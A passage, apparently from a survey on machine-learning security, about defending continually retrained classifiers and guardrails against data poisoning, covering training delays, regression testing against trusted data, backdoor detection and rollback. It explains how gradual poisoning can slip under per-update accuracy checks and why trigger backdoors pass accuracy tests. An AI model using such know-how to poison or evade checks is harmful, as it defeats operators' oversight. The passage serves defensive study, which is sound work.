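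The guarantee depends on assumptions that a deployed classifier may not meet. The model must be linear, and the clean data must keep the same distribution, which rules out concept drift. Each new point must also have the same small probability of being poisoned. An attacker who sends many points in a row breaks this assumption. Limiting how many points are accepted from each source and in each period would make it more realistic. The guarantee also covers average damage over a long time, while some attackers need the classifier to fail only once.

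### Delaying and testing a new version

A delay between collecting data and training on it gives the operator time to notice an attack and slows down an attacker who tests each new version. The faster the data drifts, the more the delay hurts performance. The F1 score of the frozen Android detector that Chen and colleagues tested fell by 0.23 in six months, so a week's delay would lower it by about 0.01 if the decline was steady. A week's delay could do much more harm to a guardrail facing a new jailbreak that already works, because the jailbreak would keep working all week.

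Before releasing a new model, the operator can compare it with the previous one on trusted data. Lin and colleagues do this after every round of training, using a test set that the attacker can't see. They accept the new model unless its accuracy has fallen by more than a fixed amount, and they refresh the test set periodically if the data change.

If the operator compares each new version only with the previous one, an attacker can lower accuracy gradually. With a tolerated drop of one percentage point per update, 20 updates could lower accuracy by nearly 20 points without any of them failing the test. A second comparison with a fixed older version would catch this. The older version may do badly on new kinds of data, so the operator also needs recent trusted examples to tell whether the new version is an improvement.

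A backdoor can pass both comparisons, because accuracy tests use ordinary inputs and the backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger. If 0.1% of the test emails contained the trigger, a backdoor that worked every time would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Usually none contain it, so accuracy does not change. A larger test set of the same kind would not help much.

To find a backdoor, the operator has to test inputs with the trigger. In the earlier example of newsletters with an odd string in the footer, the operator could notice that the string is common in recently labelled mail, add it to known spam and check whether the verdicts change. This works only if someone can pick out the suspicious feature, which is much harder for a faint pattern in an image. Other methods examine the finished model for signs of a backdoor or slightly alter each input to disrupt a possible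 trigger. The Double-Cross paper suggests both but tests neither, and it warns that inconspicuous triggers may be difficult for some detection methods to catch.

### Rolling back

If an attack gets through, the operator can restore an earlier version of the model, but this works only if that version predates the poison. In the attack by Pang and colleagues, the last version before the collapse was already poisoned. A gradual attack like the boiling frog can last for months, so operators need to keep versions that go back further than the longest attack they expect.

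An operator who restores the model also has to find and remove the suspect examples before retraining, because any poisoned data left in the training set will corrupt the model again. If they recorded where each example came from, they can delete one source's data and retrain on the rest, which preserves most of what the classifier has learned since. Without such records, they may have to discard all the data from the period of the attack. The classifier then loses that period's adaptation, and its accuracy may fall back towards that of a model frozen when the attack began.
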